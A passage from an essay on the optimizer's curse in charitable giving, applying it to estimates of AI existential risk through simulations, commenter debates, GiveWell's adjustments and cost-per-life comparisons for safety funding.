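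| Error of three orders of magnitude | Roughly 100 times higher than the original |
| All estimates 1,000 times lower on average | Still at least 10-fold |

The top estimate came out too low only when he combined a very low exponent, ten threats, an error of one order of magnitude and a strong bias toward low estimates. When he pushed everything the other way, it was a trillion times too high. That requires a much lower floor than the original one in ten million, because with the original floor even an estimate of 100% would be at most ten million times too high.

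The number of threats is debatable. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives estimates for ten, which would suggest the 1,000-fold figure. But titotal also counts threats that researchers considered briefly and dropped, such as "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything. Researchers might have kept grey goo on the list if their rough calculation had been different.

He chose a power law because it roughly fits deaths in wars and terrorist attacks, the energy of asteroid impacts and the intensity of floods, with exponents mostly between 2 and 3. Each of these distributions covers events of one kind, but the simulation needs a distribution across different kinds of threat, and he admits that the step from one to the other is not very strong. He thinks the choice works against his own conclusion, though, because a heavy tail puts wide gaps between the most dangerous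 threats, so errors have to be larger to change their order.

The error of two orders of magnitude is based on how far experts' estimates are from each other, which may differ from how far they are from the truth. For AI, titotal argued in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that past deaths can't show how accurate such estimates are. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and a trend for today's systems would be little help in predicting the risk from future ones.

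The 60,000-fold figure is a median, but a donor who maximizes expected value needs an average. Suppose an evaluator estimates a threat's probability at 1%. Under the simulation's original assumptions, Bayes's rule gives this threat a median true probability of about 1 in 3 million but an average of about 1 in 85,000, because a few such threats really are dangerous. The donor should therefore divide the estimate by about 850, rather than by the nearly 30,000 a median-based correction would give. An 850-fold cut is still drastic, but it is much smaller than 60,000-fold.

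titotal argues that a threat's place at the top of the list is new information, which justifies lowering its probability this far even if we have learned nothing about the threat itself. Similarly, the winner of an auction can infer that they probably bid too much. The argument holds for someone who knows only that a threat came first. But Smith and Winkler showed that rank adds nothing once an evaluator has combined each estimate with the right prior, so the case for the correction depends on the assumed prior and error.

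### Grounded and speculative threats

A simulation that gives every threat the same error can't show whether ranking inflates AI risk more than other risks, so titotal ran it with 50 grounded threats, whose errors had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and 50 speculative threats, whose errors had a standard deviation of two. The true probabilities of both groups came from the same power law.

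In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. The errors were smaller for grounded threats, so the evaluator could find some of the worst ones, but the top speculative threat was not much more dangerous than a speculative threat picked at random.

titotal compares this with Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, which were about 1 in 10 for AI and about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The AI estimate is 100 times the nuclear one, a smaller ratio than the 175 that errors alone produced in the simulation. So titotal says Ord could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater threat if he thought his AI estimate much more uncertain than his nuclear one. He adds that Ord doesn't have to conclude this, because it depends on how certain Ord is of each figure.

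That dependence is very strong. If the simulation's power law is the prior for both threats, and Ord's estimates have an error of one order of magnitude for nuclear war and two for AI, the average true probability is about 1 in 14,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 32,000 for AI, so nuclear war ranks higher. If the error for AI is one and a half orders of magnitude instead, the average for AI rises to about 1 in 3,700, nearly four times the average for nuclear war. Nobody knows the error in Ord's AI estimate well enough to choose between 1.5 and 2 orders of magnitude.

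### When an extreme estimate is a warning

In these simulations, an evaluator correcting the estimates would know how large the errors usually are, but donors often don't. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) studies what an extreme result means when the usual size of the errors is unknown. It examines whether the most successful people and firms are also the most able.

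In one of their models, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains in plain terms, agents with different levels of skill go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. If this feedback is strong, the agents with the most successes are less skilled on average than those who did moderately well. Highly skilled agents are rare and would succeed most of the time anyway, so the luckiest of the many moderately skilled agents fill the top places. A second model replaced the feedback with random noise and gave similar results.

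The same thing can happen with estimates of causes. In a fictional example, causes have true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the estimates have an error of 0.5 and half have an error of 5, and the donor can't tell which are which. Bayes's rule then gives:

| Estimate | Chance that the error is 0.5 | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.84 |
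| 3 | 13% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.18 |

The donor should prefer a cause with an estimate of 2 to one with an estimate of 4. A reliable estimate would almost never be as high as 4, so an estimate that high is probably unreliable. An estimate would have to be about 22 to equal an estimate of 2 after adjustment. Karnofsky got a similar result by assuming that the error grows with the estimate, whereas here the donor infers the larger error from the estimate.

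When all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though its true value tends to be lower than estimated. If some estimates are less reliable than others and the donor can't tell which, the option with the highest estimate can be a worse choice than the one with the second highest.

There is some evidence for this pattern outside the models. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a Top 20 hit could expect their next single to reach no higher than about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had reached positions 22 to 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. In a Swedish study that Oikofuge discusses, the average cognitive test scores of 49,000 men stopped rising with earnings above about 600,000 kronor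 a year and fell slightly at the very top. This fits the theory less closely, because a cognitive test measures only one of the abilities a well-paid job requires.

In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated repeated selection among 50 firms, each with high or low skill. Performance depended on both skill and luck, and in every period new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When each firm kept its initial luck and extreme luck was common, the share of skilled firms rose at first but then fell back to about half, its starting level. When luck changed every period, the share kept rising.

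People often defend AI-risk estimates on the grounds that they have survived years of debate. Survival should count in their favour if each round of debate brings independent evidence, but much less if the same mistaken argument convinces people every time. titotal thinks AI risk is closer to the second case, because no experiment directly tests the probability of extinction and the researchers influence each other. He adds that if debate cut a 50,000-fold overestimate by a factor of 100, the estimate would still be 500 times too high.

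Denrell and Liu show that an extreme performance is a bad sign if it requires luck, but not if skill alone could produce it. Similarly, a 10% estimate of extinction risk should make a donor suspicious only if real risks are hardly ever that high.

### The dispute over the parameters

The simulation's settings make real risks that high very rare. With an exponent of 2 and a floor of one in ten million, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more is about one in a thousand. An estimate of several percent is therefore almost certainly a large overestimate. A commenter, Jack_S, objected that titotal had assumed away high-probability threats and that the simulated evaluators never revise their views in response to evidence.

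In reply to a related worry, he says that the floor has no effect on the overestimate. That is true within limits, since raising the floor tenfold makes both the true probabilities and the estimates ten times higher, but no estimate can exceed 100%. With a floor of one in ten thousand, the most dangerous of the 100 threats would typically have a true probability of about 1.4%, and no estimate could be more than 10,000 times too high. The simulation can't show that the true risk from AI is tiny, because the floor determines how large the true risks are.

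The most popular criticism came from another commenter, dan.pandori, who thought the simulation's parameters fully explained its result. Most of the true risks lie within two orders of magnitude of each other, which he considered far too narrow a range, while the errors span about eight, which he considered probably too wide. When errors vary that much more than the true risks, the top estimate has to be badly wrong.

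Clara Torres Latorre replied that the simulation offers no easy way to spread out the true risks. Adding more threats would spread them out, but it would also give the evaluator more chances to make an enormous error, and the second effect is stronger. Lowering the exponent avoids this problem. A commenter called Arepo agreed that true risks should vary more but saw no reason to expect small errors, since some people put certain risks close to 100%. dan.pandori conceded that his case for smaller errors was very weak, though he suggested that averaging many people's estimates would remove some of the noise. He was mostly arguing that a model with such silly results is probably wrong.

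titotal reran the simulation with both parameters moved in the direction of the criticism. He lowered the exponent to 1.5, which makes high true probabilities more common, and the error to one and a half orders of magnitude. In the run he posted, the most dangerous threat was ten million times as dangerous as the least dangerous one, but the top estimate was still about 10,000 times too high. Over many runs the median overestimate was more than 100-fold.

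The rerun still produced an inflation of more than 100-fold, which would matter to any donor, so the curse doesn't depend entirely on extreme settings. But the 50,000-fold figure is unreliable, because two moderate changes lowered the median overestimate by a factor of several hundred, and there are no data on extinction for checking which settings are right. titotal suggests giving researchers a similar ranking task with known answers, but he hasn't tried this.

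Another commenter, simon, pointed out that donors should compare what an extra dollar achieves, but the simulation ranks threats only by their size. Spending on a large risk that nobody can reduce is a poor use of money. The simulation therefore leaves out uncertainty about how much a donation would lower the risk, which is what Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about.

titotal doesn't think people should ignore these threats. A nuclear bomb in a city would be a disaster even if humanity survived, and he says AI already causes harm that could grow. But he calls it "straight up crazy" to put all available effort into one existential risk when so little is known about any of them.

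The curse alone doesn't justify that advice, since splitting the money saved fewer lives in his own experiments with equal errors. MaxReith, another commenter, gave a different reason for spreading effort: each additional person working on a threat may reduce it by less than the last. Without such diminishing returns, a donor does best to fund the cause with the highest adjusted value.

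## The argument that no formula can make the correction

The commenters who disputed titotal's settings had no data on extinction that could settle the dispute. Chris Smith (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler) thinks donors in this position should stop looking for the right settings. He was a research analyst at GiveWell for about two and a half years, and for most of that time he was the main person responsible for its cost-effectiveness analyses. In the 2019 essay *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic), he argues that the curse is a serious problem for speculative causes and that no formula can correct for it.

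Smith was writing for effective altruists, people who use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can. They have compared many causes and are often very uncertain about the ones they favour, which makes the curse worse. Avoiding explicit estimates doesn't protect them. Someone who compares projects by intuition, and picks a cheap one because it seems to have a small chance of solving an enormous problem, is still choosing the highest of several noisy estimates.

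### Wrong-way reductions

Smith accepts that Bayes's rule may work very well for an organisation with long records of what it expected from its projects and what they achieved. Donors choosing among causes rarely have such records. Nobody has rigorously measured the effects of most charitable programmes, and new causes have not yet had any effects to measure. These donors therefore have no well-founded prior or error model to put into the formula.

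He calls the Bayesian remedy a wrong-way reduction, a term from the writer David Chapman. A wrong-way reduction replaces a hard problem with a method that looks simple but causes more trouble than the original, usually because it requires something people don't have.

Smith compares the way effective altruists treat Bayes's rule to the way some of the evangelical Christians he grew up among treated the Bible. They told him to settle questions about how to live by following it. This works for some questions, such as which god to worship, where the Bible is clear. But the Bible forbids murder and also prescribes executions, so it doesn't settle whether abortion is wrong, and it gives no clear answer about whether to leave a partner or start a business. Believers could always find someone in the church to explain the difficulties away, but outsiders seldom found the explanations convincing.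 Smith thinks Bayes's rule similarly works where a good prior exists, and that people invent a prior where one doesn't.

The invented numbers can vary widely. When Smith forces himself to say how likely it is that someone will build a working computer copy of a human brain in his lifetime, he thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000. The estimated value of a project that depends on this technology would be 100 times as high under his second guess as under his first. He calls such figures hazy probabilities and objects to treating them like the odds of a coin toss.

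A common way to get a prior without data is to treat every possibility as equally likely. This is fine if a friend is waiting in a coffee shop one block away and you don't know in which direction, because a wrong guess only means a short walk. Smith thinks it would be dangerous for a charity that hands out vitamins at three times the dose in the research. The charity should ask vitamin experts instead of assuming that the extra dose is equally likely to do more or less good than the research suggests.

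Karnofsky preferred to rely on his intuition as a prior. Smith replies that if Karnofsky really had a prior, he could draw it and do the calculation, even if he could justify it only poorly. The Coverage Critic essay agrees with much of Karnofsky's advice but calls it ordinary critical thinking, not a Bayesian adjustment.

### Expected value at the wrong level

Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's 2011 GiveWell post, didn't expect donors to use it for precise calculations either. In the comments, he explained that he meant the adjustment to show that a raw estimate is misleading. He thought using it to calculate a better figure was much harder, because donors can't put numbers on all the information it requires. In the fictional example at the start, the adjustment would give the donor a reason not to believe that a million dollars of AI safety work saves 800 lives, but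 not a reliable number to use instead.

Amodei also thought that expected value is often the wrong level of abstraction. He compared using it to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on earth, which is valid in principle but impossible to do, and wouldn't help explain the war. Promoting the rule of law, for example, does good through small changes in the behaviour of millions of people. It's easier to judge that stable societies are very good for people than to calculate the effect of each change. He added that once people have written down numbers and probabilities, they tend to forget the caveats.

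For future threats such as advanced biological weapons, he thought donors should first ask whether anyone knows enough to act. He was confident that a detailed calculation would support acting if someone did, and thought donors would learn little from it if no one did. At the time, he said the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war.

Another commenter, Jonah S., replied that the true values of charitable projects may differ by many orders of magnitude and that intuition often misses these differences. He wanted more calculation when choosing among catastrophic risks. Using Amodei's question, we can rule out a cause that nobody knows how to help, but we can't rank two causes that both pass.

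### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky described an alternative to relying on one calculation. In sequence thinking, a donor builds a single model, makes a best guess for every step and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the donor looks at the decision through several models, such as an explicit estimate, expert opinion and the track record of similar projects. The donor weights each model by how likely its conclusion is to hold up under further investigation. A very uncertain model gets little influence, however large its estimate. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty counts no more than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

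Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might make space colonization more likely. The sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, which leaves a quarter of it, and cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which leaves one part in 8,000. Even after these cuts, the space charity ranks higher if its raw estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's.

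A simplified, fictional example of cluster thinking shows how a cap changes the choice. Suppose expert opinion favours a malaria charity over AI safety by a factor of 3, the track record of similar charities favours it by a factor of 5, and the quality of the organisation favours it by a factor of 2. Together they favour malaria by a factor of 30. The explicit estimate favours AI safety, but a donor considers it so uncertain that they count it as a factor of 10 at most.

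| Explicit estimate favours AI safety by | Choice without the cap | Choice with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Malaria, by 3 times | Malaria, by 3 times |
| 1,000 times | AI safety, by 33 times | Malaria, by 3 times |
| 1,000,000 times | AI safety, by 33,000 times | Malaria, by 3 times |

One reason for a cap is that a single bad guess can ruin a long calculation. Karnofsky cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument for having one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival, which depends on ten claims that Hanson considers 50% to 80% likely. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the result is at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who has thought of an excellent reason to jump from a height. The person would use the same impaired judgement to decide how much to discount that reason, so a fixed limit on strange arguments is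 safer.

But a cap also ignores real differences in scale. In a comment on the post, Robert Wiblin imagined a space charity that already has the top score for importance. If scientists then discovered that the universe is 10²² times larger than they had thought, the charity's score would stay the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking makes fewer mistakes but makes them where the stakes are highest, so it could improve the typical result and still lower the average. Karnofsky disagreed, replying that sequence thinking leads to some choices that are clearly irrational, not just wrong most of the time.

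Nick Beckstead, who had worked at GiveWell, thought that a possible nuclear meltdown should be able to outweigh more certain worries about being rude or breaking company policy. He also found a problem in the post's technical supplement, where Karnofsky combines models by weighting each estimate by the inverse of its error variance. Suppose one model gives an action a value of 1,000 with an error of 10, and another gives it a value of 10,000 with an error of 100. The combined estimate is about 1,089, although a value that low is almost impossible under the second model.

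Beckstead's first instinct was to give each model a probability of being right and average the results, which at even odds comes to 5,500. This method doesn't limit how far an extreme estimate can raise the average. If a donor gives a 1% chance to a model in which AI safety does a million times as much good as malaria work, AI safety still comes out about 10,000 times better on average. Inverse-variance weighting makes sense when the models are independent measurements of the same thing, but averaging by probability makes more sense when they are rival accounts of the world and only one can be right. In that case, the extreme claim can still raise the average a great deal.

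Karnofsky still thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it produces ideas that conventional wisdom would reject. He admitted that he had at first dismissed some people's views on the most worrying global catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, but later learned that their research was more thorough than he had thought.

### GiveWell's adjustments

In December 2023, GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* answered critics who wanted the organization to model uncertainty explicitly to protect against the optimizer's curse. GiveWell lowers doubtful inputs before they enter the calculation and applies no separate correction for the curse to its final estimates.

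Its deworming estimate relies on a trial in Kenya, in which children who received treatment went on to earn 10% more per year as adults. GiveWell multiplies this effect by 0.13, which leaves 1.3%. It gives two reasons: nobody has replicated the result elsewhere, and the treatment had too little effect on things like years of schooling to make such a large rise in income plausible. GiveWell treats other programmes more gently when the trials behind them are better:

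| Programme | Multiplier | GiveWell's view of the evidence | Error the formula would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deworming | 0.13 | One unreplicated result that seems too large | 2.6 |
| Vitamin A | 0.74 | Many trials, but possibly weaker ones, and an unclear mechanism | 0.6 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs | About 1 | Many good trials with consistent results | Close to 0 |

The last column shows how large the error would have to be, in standard deviations of the prior, for the shrinkage formula to give the same multiplier with a prior mean of zero. These figures don't come from GiveWell, which uses no formal Bayesian technique here.

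GiveWell adjusts the inputs because it finds it easier to judge whether a rise in income is plausible than whether a final cost-effectiveness figure is. One critic, Noah Haber, suggested ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of the possible results. GiveWell replied that this would penalize uncertain programmes twice, since it has already lowered their inputs. The blog post *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* applied an explicit Bayesian adjustment to GiveWell's final estimates, although its author no longer endorses all of its arguments.

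GiveWell also found that it had sometimes trusted noisy data too much. Tests of whether insecticide still kills mosquitoes gave results from 0% to 100% within many countries, and GiveWell simply averaged them. As a result, it lowered the estimated effect of bed nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. One fix it considered was moving each country's figure toward a regional average. This is ordinary shrinkage with a prior taken from data. Smith's objection is therefore weaker for grounded causes, where similar cases often provide a value to shrink toward.

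Even so, GiveWell says it can't tell whether 0.13 is the right multiplier, because nobody observes the true effect of deworming on income. It still treats its cost-effectiveness estimates as the most important consideration, but it also asks what experts think and whether the charity has a good record, and it doesn't always convert the answers into numbers.

### Whether donors can avoid choosing a prior

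Some readers of Smith's essay replied that donors can't avoid weighting their estimates. A donor who turns down a cause with a very high estimate has given that estimate a low weight, whether or not they write the weight down, and an unwritten weight is harder for others to criticize. One commenter added that if several priors seem reasonable to a donor, the donor's real prior is some mixture of them. He thought all of Smith's practical advice already made sense in Bayesian terms.

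The cap in the fictional example supports this reply. With a cap of 10 the donor chooses malaria, but with a cap of 100 the donor would choose AI safety. The cap therefore has the same function as a prior, and the donor has no more data for choosing a cap than for choosing a prior.

Smith answered that he does not object to Bayesian methods in the abstract. He doubts that people facing poorly understood uncertainty can choose priors good enough to make explicit calculation work better than scepticism, hunches and further research. He pointed out that venture capitalists have a lot of money at stake and rarely seem to make Bayesian calculations. The commenter, a former intern at a small venture capital firm, said that investors do use plenty of numbers, but cruder ones. Neither had evidence about which method leads to better decisions.

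The commenters are right that every choice implies some weighting, but a donor doesn't always need to know the exact weight. In the first section's example, the malaria charity is the better choice whenever the error in the AI safety estimate is above about 1.2, so a donor who can't say whether the error is 2 or 5 can still choose. The formula is much less useful if the donor can't rule out an error of 1.

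Smith later said he had partly aimed to show, without saying much about AI, that it was unreasonable to think human-level AI had a decent chance of arriving soon. His argument about hazy probabilities doesn't show this, because if nobody can give a reliable probability, we can't be confident that the chance is low.

### Looking good under several models

Smith advises favouring options that look good under several different models, funding work whose results people can observe soon, and preparing society for problems that nobody can predict. Bed nets are his example of an option that looks good under several models. Besides the trials and the falls in malaria after large campaigns, there is separate evidence for each step by which nets save lives: insecticide kills mosquitoes, it still works on a net, and people under nets get fewer infectious bites.

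A donor who follows this advice still picks the option that looks best, so errors still affect the choice. Another commenter made this point, and Smith agreed that using several models doesn't remove the curse.

In Smith and Winkler's example of three worthless options, averaging four independent models of each option would halve the error and cut the average disappointment from 0.85 to 0.42. But shared mistakes limit the gain, as they did with Karnofsky's repeated estimates. If half of the error variance for each option comes from a mistake that all its models share, averaging four models would cut the disappointment only to 0.67, and averaging an unlimited number only to 0.60.

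## The argument that AI safety keeps its priority

A donor can accept both corrections and still put AI safety first or near the top. People who do so argue that they and others came to worry about AI risk through reasoning, not by picking the top item from a list of noisy estimates. They also argue that the case needs neither a tiny probability nor trillions of future lives, so the estimates could be far off and the conclusion would still hold. And they can point out that Karnofsky and Amodei, who made the case for sceptical priors, later made AI risk the main focus of their work.

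### Where the concern about AI came from

The optimizer's curse inflates an estimate when someone chooses it for being high. titotal agrees that the curse wouldn't affect a researcher who picked one threat at random and estimated only that one. Many people who worry about AI think they are in a similar position, since they have never estimated the danger from supervolcanoes or anything else.

A 2021 interview with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell, gives some support for this. In a passage quoted by a commenter on titotal's post, she said that the funder's team for near-term causes went through lists of hundreds of options and calculated the good done per dollar. The team for long-term causes, which handled AI, used such estimates far less and followed philosophical arguments to causes that perhaps ten people were working on.

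titotal replies that informal estimates are still estimates. He also thinks people ask each other about AI, and not about supervolcanoes, because somebody once ranked AI as a serious threat. Anyone who shares the mistaken beliefs behind that ranking will repeat its error, with or without a list.

The argument for AI safety is older than any ranking of threats. In 1951, Alan Turing said we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Five years later, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention humans need to make, as long as it was docile enough to stay under control. These warnings were about what such machines might do and didn't depend on comparing AI with other threats.

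Jack_S, the commenter who objected to titotal's settings, thinks several people identified the risk independently, often long before anyone put a number on it. He cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Chinese academics as coming from completely different intellectual traditions. He thinks tracing all their worries back to one inflated estimate requires wild assumptions.

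titotal does trace most of it back. In 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to found the Singularity Institute, thought the top threat was a war fought with nanotechnology and expected it by 2015. A few years later he had decided that AI was worse, and he wrote about it in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Ord worked before he published his own list of risks in 2020. Effective altruists mixed with both men's followers from the beginning, became the most influential group in the study of existential risk, and passed the high estimates on to everyone else. If the early enthusiasts had worried about alien invasions, titotal imagines, effective altruists might now be arguing about UFO sightings.

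A high estimate could spread through a group without much persuasion. In a forecasting tournament that titotal cites, the organisers offered money for persuasive arguments, but few participants changed their minds, which makes it less likely that a high estimate spread mainly through debate. But titotal also suggests that people with high estimates are keener to recruit others and that people with low estimates may leave in annoyance. The group's average can then rise even if no member changes their mind.

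Both accounts could be partly right, because the age of an idea is weak evidence that a risk estimate is accurate. The early work of Turing, Wiener and Good shows that AI wasn't a random entry on somebody's list, but it doesn't establish whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%. The three weren't fully independent either, since Turing and Good had worked together as wartime codebreakers.

To decide between the accounts, a historian would need to know when each prominent person began to worry about AI and what they had read by then. Hinton and Bengio became prominent critics in 2023, nine years after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience. Letters or lectures from before 2014 that express the same worry would support Jack_S's case. Yudkowsky considered at least two other threats, and knowing which threats he and other early thinkers dropped would show how much selection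 took place.

If founder effects explain the high estimates of AI risk, people far from effective altruism should give much lower ones. Shulman and Thornley's chapter on catastrophe policy cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. That is half of Ord's 10%, so it fits Jack_S's account better. But the argument had been public for years by 2022, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Evidence from recent AI systems could now matter more than who first thought of the argument.

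Even if Jack_S is right, a donor should still shrink the estimate, because Karnofsky's argument for a sceptical prior applies even to a single rough figure that nobody selected. If different people reached their estimates independently, the errors would partly cancel out, so the donor could shrink the average less.

Selection can also make people underestimate AI risk. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that when several companies or countries could deploy a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. If ten developers make independent, unbiased estimates of the danger with normally distributed errors, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations too low, by the same arithmetic as the optimizer's curse. Even if a donor is right to distrust the highest estimate on a list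 of threats, the developer who takes the risk may be relying on the lowest estimate of that threat.

### Counting only people alive today

Early on, Karnofsky objected to arguments that multiplied a tiny probability by an astronomical number of future people. The following calculation uses neither, though its inputs are made up. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, which is 80 million expected deaths. Suppose also that $1 billion of safety work lowers this risk from 1% to 0.99%. The work then saves 800,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each.

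The probability becomes small again when one person gives a small amount. In this example, a $1,000 donation lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion. But Karnofsky accepts small probabilities when they are well founded, and this one is a small share of the reduction achieved by the full $1 billion. However, nobody has good evidence about how large that total reduction is.

We can judge whether $1,250 is cheap by comparing it with two other figures. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life through the best charities with good evidence at $3,500 to $5,500. The other figure is the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation currently sets it at $14.2 million. That is the total if 10,000 people each pay $1,420 to lower their risk of death by one in 10,000, which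 saves one life on average. Britain is willing to pay about $1 million, according to Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life*.

The table shows how the result changes if the safety work has a smaller benefit than the calculation assumes. The last column counts only Americans, about 330 million of the world's eight billion people.

| Benefit divided by | Cost per life saved | Multiple of GiveWell's cost | Cost per American life saved |
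|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,250 | 0.2 to 0.4 | About $30,000 |
| 10 | $12,500 | 2 to 4 | About $300,000 |
| 100 | $125,000 | 23 to 36 | About $3 million |
| 1,000 | $1.25 million | 230 to 360 | About $30 million |

AI safety loses first place after a small discount. Dividing its benefit by 3 puts it behind GiveWell's cheapest charity, and dividing by 5 puts it behind all four. But it is still worth some funding after much larger discounts. Counting everyone in the world, the cost per life stays below the American figure of $14.2 million until the benefit is divided by about 11,000. If the US government counted only its own citizens, the limit would be about 470.

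The original settings of titotal's simulation imply dividing an estimate of 1% by about 850, although a prior with heavier tails would imply a smaller divisor. Dividing by 850 raises the cost of saving a life through AI safety to about $1.1 million. GiveWell's charities could save 190 to 300 people for that amount. AI safety work would still look worthwhile to a government that valued every life in the world at $14.2 million, but not to one that counted only American lives.

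Donors who also care about people who would never be born can discount the estimate for AI safety more heavily and still put it first. If they think human extinction would be ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, AI safety stays ahead of GiveWell's charities until the estimate is discounted by a factor of roughly 30 to 40. Without that extra weight on extinction, AI safety comes first only if the estimate is less than about three times too high, which is a demanding standard for an estimate based largely on judgement.

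### Catastrophes and the US government

Carl Shulman, who has advised Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley make a more careful version of this argument. They avoid relying on future generations for two reasons. Many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed, and anyone who does accept it could justify imposing extreme costs on living people for a minuscule reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley therefore ask whether preventing catastrophes passes the ordinary cost-benefit test that American agencies apply to road safety:

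1. They start with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade.
2. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, out of a world population of under nine billion. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
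3. They list measures against all three threats that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They expect these to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average.
4. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the official range for 2021, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

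The benefit exceeds the cost even though Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures at several steps. Americans alive today would receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, so the measures are worth the money even to people who don't care about anyone born later. Shulman and Thornley think the measures would actually lower the risk by about 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

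They don't claim that these measures are the cheapest way to save a life, and their figures suggest otherwise. A reduction of 0.1 points saves five million people worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. Even with a reduction of 0.5 points, the cost per life is $16,000, about three to five times GiveWell's.

The package also provides little evidence about AI work on its own, because the whole of it could pass the cost-benefit test even if the AI work achieved nothing. Pandemic measures account for about 94% of the costs that Shulman and Thornley list, and AI safety and governance for at most $10 billion, or about 3%. The case for the pandemic measures is grounded in evidence and doesn't depend on the risk of a global catastrophe. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and one pandemic of that size per century is enough to justify the spending.

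We can apply the same test to the AI work alone. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the decade's risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of about 1% per decade, so the work would have to remove only about 1/700 of that risk. But if the 1% is 850 times too high, as titotal's original settings imply, even removing the whole risk wouldn't be worth $10 billion to a government that counts only Americans and values each life at $7 million.

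Matching GiveWell's charities is much harder. At $10 billion, AI work would have to produce between a third and a little over half of the 0.1-point reduction. If the package lowers the risk by 0.5 points, AI work would have to produce only 7% to 11% of the reduction.

### How much a billion dollars would change

All of these results depend on how much the work lowers the risk. The simple calculation assumed that $1 billion removes a hundredth of it. People have at least argued at length about whether the risk from AI is 1%, but this assumption has far less support. Nobody has observed safety research preventing an AI catastrophe, and we have no world without safety research to compare with ours.

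Shulman and Thornley defend their own figure by asking readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that resemble ours in 2025 and differ only where we are uncertain. They claim that their measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, and call this a low bar. The picture makes the claim easier to understand but isn't evidence for it, because a figure of one in a million would fit the picture equally well.

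The assumption that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk seems optimistic as an average over large sums, since at that rate $100 billion would remove all of it. The first billion could reduce the risk more than later ones, because people can begin with the most promising projects, but much of the easy work may already have funding.

Safety work could also raise the risk. Amodei worried in 2011 that people trying to defuse the bomb might set it off. For example, research that makes AI systems more reliable could encourage companies to deploy them sooner. Suppose a donor thinks that $1 billion has a 25% chance of lowering the risk by a hundredth, a 15% chance of raising it by the same amount, and a 60% chance of making no difference. On average, the money then lowers the risk by only a thousandth, and the cost per life saved rises from $1,250 to $12,500. If the 1% estimate of the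 risk is also ten times too high, the cost rises to $125,000.

The reduction that $1 billion must achieve depends on what the donor wants to show:

| To match | Share of a 1% risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| GiveWell's cheapest charity, at $3,500 per life | 1 in 280 |
| GiveWell's most expensive top charity, at $5,500 per life | 1 in 440 |
| The US value of a statistical life, counting only Americans | About 1 in 47,000 |
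| The US value of a statistical life, counting everyone | About 1 in 1.1 million |

A donor who wants to put AI safety first therefore has to know the effect of the work quite precisely. To justify some government spending, it may be enough to believe that the work helps more than it harms and that the risk isn't tiny. Shulman and Thornley say of their risk estimates that it is often enough for the true figure to be above some low value. Some of the first money could also fund research into whether the work helps at all.

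### Karnofsky and Amodei change their minds

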